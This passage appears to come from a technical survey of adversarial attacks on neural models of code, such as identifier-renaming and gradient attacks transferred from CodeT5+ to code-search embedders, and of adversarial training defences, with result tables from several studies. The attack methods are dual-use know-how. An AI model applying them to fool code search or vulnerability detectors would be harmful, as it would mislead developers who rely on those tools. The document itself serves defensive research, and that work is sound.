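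Transferring an attack can also save a lot of computation. On a sample of 1,000 pairs, the attack built on CodeT5+ raised similarity on OASIS by 18.7 points and took 47 minutes of processor time, while DAMP took 81 minutes using OASIS's own gradients. On Voyage-code-3, the attack built on CodeT5+ raised similarity by 28 points with one call per pair, while an adapted version of CodeAttack raised it by 5.2 points with about 10,800 calls per pair.

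It is still unclear why the attacks transfer. *Vulnerable Code Search* suggests that the models may have been trained on overlapping collections of code, but too few developers publish their training data for anyone to check this.

### Do extra gradient steps reduce transfer on code?

*Vulnerable Code Search* varied the number of gradient rounds from one to ten and measured the results on the surrogate and two other models, OASIS and Nomic-embed-code. The attack could rename the same identifiers in every round, so adding rounds didn't give it more places to edit.

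The first round produced a large gain. When the attack kept the best version found so far, the average similarity continued to rise, but going from five rounds to ten added less than 2 points on each of the three models. When it used the latest version, the average levelled off and fluctuated after three rounds. The study reports no steady decline on the other models like the one Dong and colleagues found for I-FGSM on images.

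Gains on different models also tended to rise together. The rank correlation between gains on the surrogate and gains on the other models was 0.56 to 0.60 when the surrogate was CodeT5+ and 0.75 to 0.88 when it was OASIS. Choosing the version that scores highest on the surrogate is therefore a reasonable strategy, although some of the correlation probably comes from snippets that are easy to attack on any model.

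This is evidence against a large overfitting effect in code search, but it is based on similarity, not changed labels. The reward for query-like words could also hide overfitting by keeping the attack close to names that transfer well. A limited search found no study that compared the transfer of single-step and iterative gradient attacks between code classifiers, so the image result remains untested for those models. A direct test would build both attacks on the same surrogate, with the same programs and number of candidate names, and count how many edited programs fool a second classifier.

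## Does training against one-step attacks protect against stronger ones?

A developer can turn these attacks into a defence by training the model on programs that fool it. Ordinary training looks for weights that give a low loss on the programs in the training set. Adversarial training looks for weights that give a low loss on the most damaging permitted version of each program:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(P, y)} \left[ \max_{P' \in \Delta(P)} J(\theta, P', y) \right]$$

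Here $\Delta(P)$ is the set of edited programs the attacker may choose from, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the training programs. The inner maximisation is the attack, and the outer minimisation is the training.

The attack has to run throughout training, because an edit that caused an error under the old weights may not cause one after the weights change. Ordinary training makes one forward and one backward pass per program. If the model trains on both the original and the attacked version, a one-step attack raises this to two or three of each, depending on whether training reuses the attack's passes on the original program. A ten-step attack raises it to eleven or twelve. A training run that normally takes a day would take two or three days with the one-step attack and eleven or twelve days with the ten-step attack.

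### How one-step training fails on images

A model can learn to resist FGSM without becoming robust. Mądry and colleagues trained the same network for small colour photographs in three ways and measured its accuracy:

| Training | Original pictures | Under FGSM | Under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
| On FGSM pictures | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| On PGD pictures | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

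The network trained on FGSM pictures misclassified every picture attacked with PGD. It was also more accurate on FGSM pictures than on the originals, which suggests that it had learned to recognise the narrow range of changes FGSM makes.

The two-number example shows how this can happen. Suppose the loss starts as $a + 0.5b$, so FGSM reaches (1, 1) with a loss of 1.5 and fools the model. Training can lower the loss at that corner by adding a curved term, $-cb^2$. With $c = 1$, this is the loss from the earlier example. FGSM still follows the gradient to (1, 1), where the loss is now only 0.5, but the highest loss in the box has fallen only to 1.0625, which is still enough to flip the label. A larger $c$ lowers the loss at the corner further, but the highest loss is $1 + 0.0625/c$, which always stays above 1.

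Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, found that starting FGSM from a random point in the box gave robustness close to that of PGD training with much less computation. The network could still collapse suddenly if the step was too large, so they ran PGD on a few pictures during training and stopped when accuracy under attack fell sharply. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, showed that a random start doesn't prevent the collapse at larger limits. They added a penalty for gradients that point in different directions within the box, which discourages the kind of curve in the example.

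A model of code could fail in the same way. It could learn to handle `count`, the name that one gradient step selects, and still make a mistake on `len`. To check for this, an experimenter has to attack the retrained model with a longer search, or with one that doesn't rely on the gradient.

### From one search step to a longer search

Yefet and colleagues trained code2vec on the sum of its loss on the original program and its loss on a version produced by a single non-targeted DAMP step. This made training about three times slower. They then attacked the retrained model with the full two-step search. Training against that search would have taken about nine forward and five backward passes per program, instead of three of each.

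They compared this with several other defences. F1 is measured on unedited programs that the original model named correctly, so the original model scores 100:

| Defence | F1 without an attack | Robustness to renaming, any wrong label | Robustness to renaming, target `run` |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 6.0% | 51.5% |
| Adversarial training | 95.0 | 68.8% | 94.5% |
| Fine-tuning on attacked programs | 85.1 | 13.6% | 68.9% |
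| Hiding unusual variable names | 97.9 | 74.4% | 96.5% |
| Training without variable names | 90.4 | 100% | 100% |

Training against one-step attacks clearly helped against a two-step search, without the kind of collapse seen on images. Robustness to an added unused variable rose even more, from about 22% to 99.3%. But the search still changed 31.2% of the correct predictions by renaming a variable. The comparison doesn't include a single-step attack on the retrained model, so we can't tell how many of those successes needed the second step. It also doesn't include a gradient-free attack on that model, which would have shown whether the gradients had become less useful to the attacker.

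Protection against targeted attacks varied by target label. DAMP's average success rate across the ten labels fell from about 39% to 7%. It fell from 89.6% to 1.1% for `mergeFrom`, but only from 17.2% to 14.9% for `clear`.

Fine-tuning takes much less computation because it trains a finished model for one pass through the data, using only attacked versions of the programs. It gave little protection and lowered F1 by 15 points. It also made one attack easier, as robustness to inserting an unused variable with `run` as the target label fell from 77.6% to 56.6%. The model therefore seems to need both original and attacked programs throughout training, although the experiment changed the length of the adversarial training and the mix of programs at the same time.

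Hiding unusual names looks like the better defence, because it requires no retraining and lowers F1 by only about two points. It finds the variable whose embedding is furthest from the average of the other names and constants in the program, and replaces the name with an "unknown" symbol if the distance exceeds a threshold. But Yefet and colleagues assume that the attacker doesn't have access to this filter. An attacker who knew the threshold could search only among names that fall below it, so the 74.4% may not hold against such an attacker.

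### From one edit to five

Ramakrishnan and colleagues tested a different kind of stronger attack, which makes five edits to a program instead of one. They trained their models on programs with one edit because there are too many sequences of five edits to search during training.

Even with one edit, they needed several shortcuts. Editing a syntax tree requires separate software that is too slow to run at every training step, so they made all the edits in advance and left placeholders for the names. They then used the gradient to fill the placeholders only once per pass through the data for the recurrent network, which trained for 10 passes, and once every two passes for code2seq, which trained for 20. Each model therefore trained on only about ten sets of names. They also chose the worst edit for a whole batch of programs instead of for each program. These shortcuts made the training attack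 weaker than a fresh one-step attack on every program. The attacked programs counted for 60% of the loss and the originals for 40%.

The comparison includes two simpler methods. Data augmentation adds one randomly edited version of each program. The random-name version of adversarial training still looks for the worst edit but fills the holes without using the gradient. These are F1 scores averaged over the four datasets, with the five-edit attack choosing its names by gradient:

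| Training | Recurrent network, unedited | Recurrent network, five edits | code2seq, unedited | code2seq, five edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 33.3 | 12.1 | 39.4 | 15.4 |
| Data augmentation | 33.7 | 18.2 | 39.6 | 15.0 |
| Adversarial, random names | 39.1 | 25.1 | 40.0 | 19.9 |
| Adversarial, names chosen by gradient | 39.1 | 29.7 | 40.4 | 23.8 |

Adversarial training with one-edit attacks more than doubled the recurrent network's score under five-edit attacks. This may be because the five edits come from the same eight types that the network saw in training. A network that has learned to ignore a strange print statement and a strange variable name separately may also ignore them together.

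Much of the protection didn't depend on the gradient. Random names account for nearly three-quarters of the recurrent network's improvement and just over half of code2seq's. Adversarial training normally lowers accuracy on unedited programs, but here the recurrent network gained almost six points. Random names produced the same gain, so the gradient can't be the reason, though a greater variety of edited programs might be.

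Code2seq improved less. Ramakrishnan and colleagues suggest this is because one edit can change several of the model's paths through the syntax tree, but they didn't test this explanation.

Their results also allow a check for the failure seen on images. If the training had only made the gradient misleading, names chosen by gradient should do no more damage than random names. On the models trained with gradient-chosen names, such names did more damage than random ones in all 16 comparisons, which cover two models, four datasets, and attacks with one edit or five. The gradient was therefore still useful to the attacker. But even the five-edit attack takes only one gradient step, so the results don't show whether the training protects against attacks that take more steps.

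### Training on a stronger attack

Srikant and colleagues retrained a recurrent network on two different attacks, the earlier one with random sites and their own strongest one, the smoothed alternating attack. These are the success rates of three attacks on the retrained networks, with one site to edit:

| Training | Earlier attack | Alternating | Alternating, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 19.87% | 23.16% | 30.25% |
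| On the earlier attack | 17.99% | 18.87% | 19.11% |
| On the smoothed alternating attack | 12.73% | 13.01% | 13.75% |

Training on the weaker attack gave substantial protection against the stronger one, lowering its success rate by about 11 points. By contrast, the stronger attack lost no effectiveness against the FGSM-trained photograph network.

The first column is harder to explain. Training on the earlier attack lowered that attack's success rate by less than two points, but cut the strongest attack's lead over it from 10.4 points to 1.1. Training may have made the loss less jagged, so that smoothing and careful site selection helped the strongest attack less. Srikant and colleagues don't test this, and the result may depend on details of how the training chose its sites.

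Training on the strongest attack, the smoothed alternating attack, lowered that attack's success by a further 5.4 points and also protected better against the earlier attack. Developers with enough compute therefore have a reason to train on it, but it requires considerably more, because a single round of the attack computes up to 20 gradients. The extra protection can't be attributed to the number of steps alone, since this attack also chooses its sites differently and smooths the loss. The comparison covers only attack success, so it doesn't show whether the stronger training made the network worse on ordinary programs.

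Zhang and colleagues also used CARROT's attacks for retraining, which raised an LSTM's robustness 13.8 times on one task. The task can't have been clone detection, where the recurrent models' robustness was already above 40% and couldn't have risen 13.8-fold. On the other two tasks it was below 2%, so the increase would have left it below 28%, and the attack would probably still have succeeded against most of the programs that the retrained LSTM classified correctly. CARROT can rename variables over many rounds, so this is evidence about training on an iterative attack.

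These studies show that training on an attack that needs little compute can help against one that needs more, which is more encouraging than the early work on images would suggest. However, none of them trained the same model on one-step and many-step versions of the same attack with everything else equal.

### Training on shifted embeddings

Several attack steps take less computation if the developer shifts the embeddings directly, without editing a program or finding a real identifier. FreeLB, which Zhu, Cheng and colleagues published in 2020 for models of ordinary text, also saves computation by using each backward pass twice.

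On each pass, FreeLB uses the input gradient to move the embeddings a little further and adds the weight gradient to a running average. After $K$ passes, it updates the weights once with that average. With $K = 3$ and no initial shift, the model trains on the original program, the program after one step, and the program after two. This takes three forward and three backward passes, about the same as the one-step training that made code2vec three times slower.

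Li, Wu and Zhao (2022) adapted this method to code in *Semantic-Preserving Adversarial Code Comprehension* and called the result SPACE. It shifts only identifier embeddings and leaves keywords such as `while` unchanged. Every occurrence of an identifier gets the same shift, so repeated names stay consistent.

They tested whether the training helped against actual renaming. The model was GraphCodeBERT, a transformer that also receives information about how data moves between variables, and the task was to detect flaws in C functions. The attacks were MHM and two versions of ALERT, one with a greedy search and one with a genetic algorithm:

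| Training | MHM | ALERT, greedy | ALERT, genetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 55.2% | 71.9% | 77.0% |
| Data augmentation | 56.2% | 69.9% | 75.9% |
| Random shifts, all tokens | 54.9% | 70.7% | 74.8% |
| Gradient shifts, all tokens | 52.4% | 69.3% | 73.5% |
| Random shifts, identifiers only | 50.3% | 65.8% | 69.5% |
| SPACE | 44.3% | 61.0% | 65.9% |

The protection partly carried over to renamed programs. SPACE lowered the success rate of each attack by about 11 points, but the genetic version of ALERT still changed two-thirds of the correct predictions. None of these attacks uses the gradient, so the improvement can't be due to misleading gradients of the kind FGSM training produced.

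Which tokens the training shifted mattered at least as much as how it chose the shifts. Random shifts to identifiers protected the model better than gradient-guided shifts to every token. Against the genetic version of ALERT, random identifier shifts accounted for about two-thirds of SPACE's improvement, and the gradient accounted for the other third. Against MHM, the gradient contributed slightly more than half.

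It's a little surprising that the protection carried over. In the example with `i` and `len`, the embeddings are about 1.03 apart, so training on shifts of up to 0.5 from `i` would never reach `len`. The shifts in SPACE appear to be far smaller. According to the published algorithm and settings, each step for this task has a length of 0.0005, so the model trains on identifier embeddings shifted by at most 0.001, which is almost certainly much less than the distance between two names. SPACE therefore can't have worked by training the model on the embeddings of other names. More likely, it made the model depend less on the exact embedding of each identifier, which would also explain why random shifts provided so much of the protection.

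SPACE also improved the model's accuracy on unedited functions, from 64.1% to 66.1%. Together with the attack results, this implies that the share of all functions the model classified correctly under the genetic version of ALERT rose from about 15% to 23%. Both figures are low for a task with two possible answers. Li and colleagues ran each experiment once because of limited computing resources, so small differences between the methods may not be reliable. They used three steps throughout, so the results don't show whether one would have been enough.

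In a code search test, several kinds of program edit, chosen in advance, lowered GraphCodeBERT's mean reciprocal rank by an average of 6.6 points out of 100 after ordinary training, 4.4 after training with gradient shifts to all tokens, and 2.1 after SPACE. This test is easier than an attack because nobody chose the edits to fool a particular model.

More recent work uses the same idea mainly to improve ordinary performance. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving vulnerability type prediction and line-level detection via adversarial training-based data augmentation*, introduced EDAT-MTL, which trains one model to identify the type of a security flaw and the lines that contain it. The method starts with random noise on the identifier embeddings, with more noise for identifiers that get more of the model's attention, and then takes three PGD steps. These are the F1 scores for identifying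 the type of flaw in C and C++ functions:

| Model | Without the shifts | With the shifts |
|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 59.7 | 72.8 |
| GraphCodeBERT | 62.6 | 73.9 |
| CodeT5 | 64.3 | 74.8 |

These large gains were all measured on unedited programs. Chen and colleagues describe the models as more robust but did not attack them, so their results support the method as a way to get more from limited training data, not as a defence. They also chose the limit on the shifts based on ordinary performance. On CodeT5, F1 was highest at a limit of 0.02 and fell to 71.1 at 0.05. A model trained with the larger limit might still resist renaming better, but finding out would require an attack with real names.
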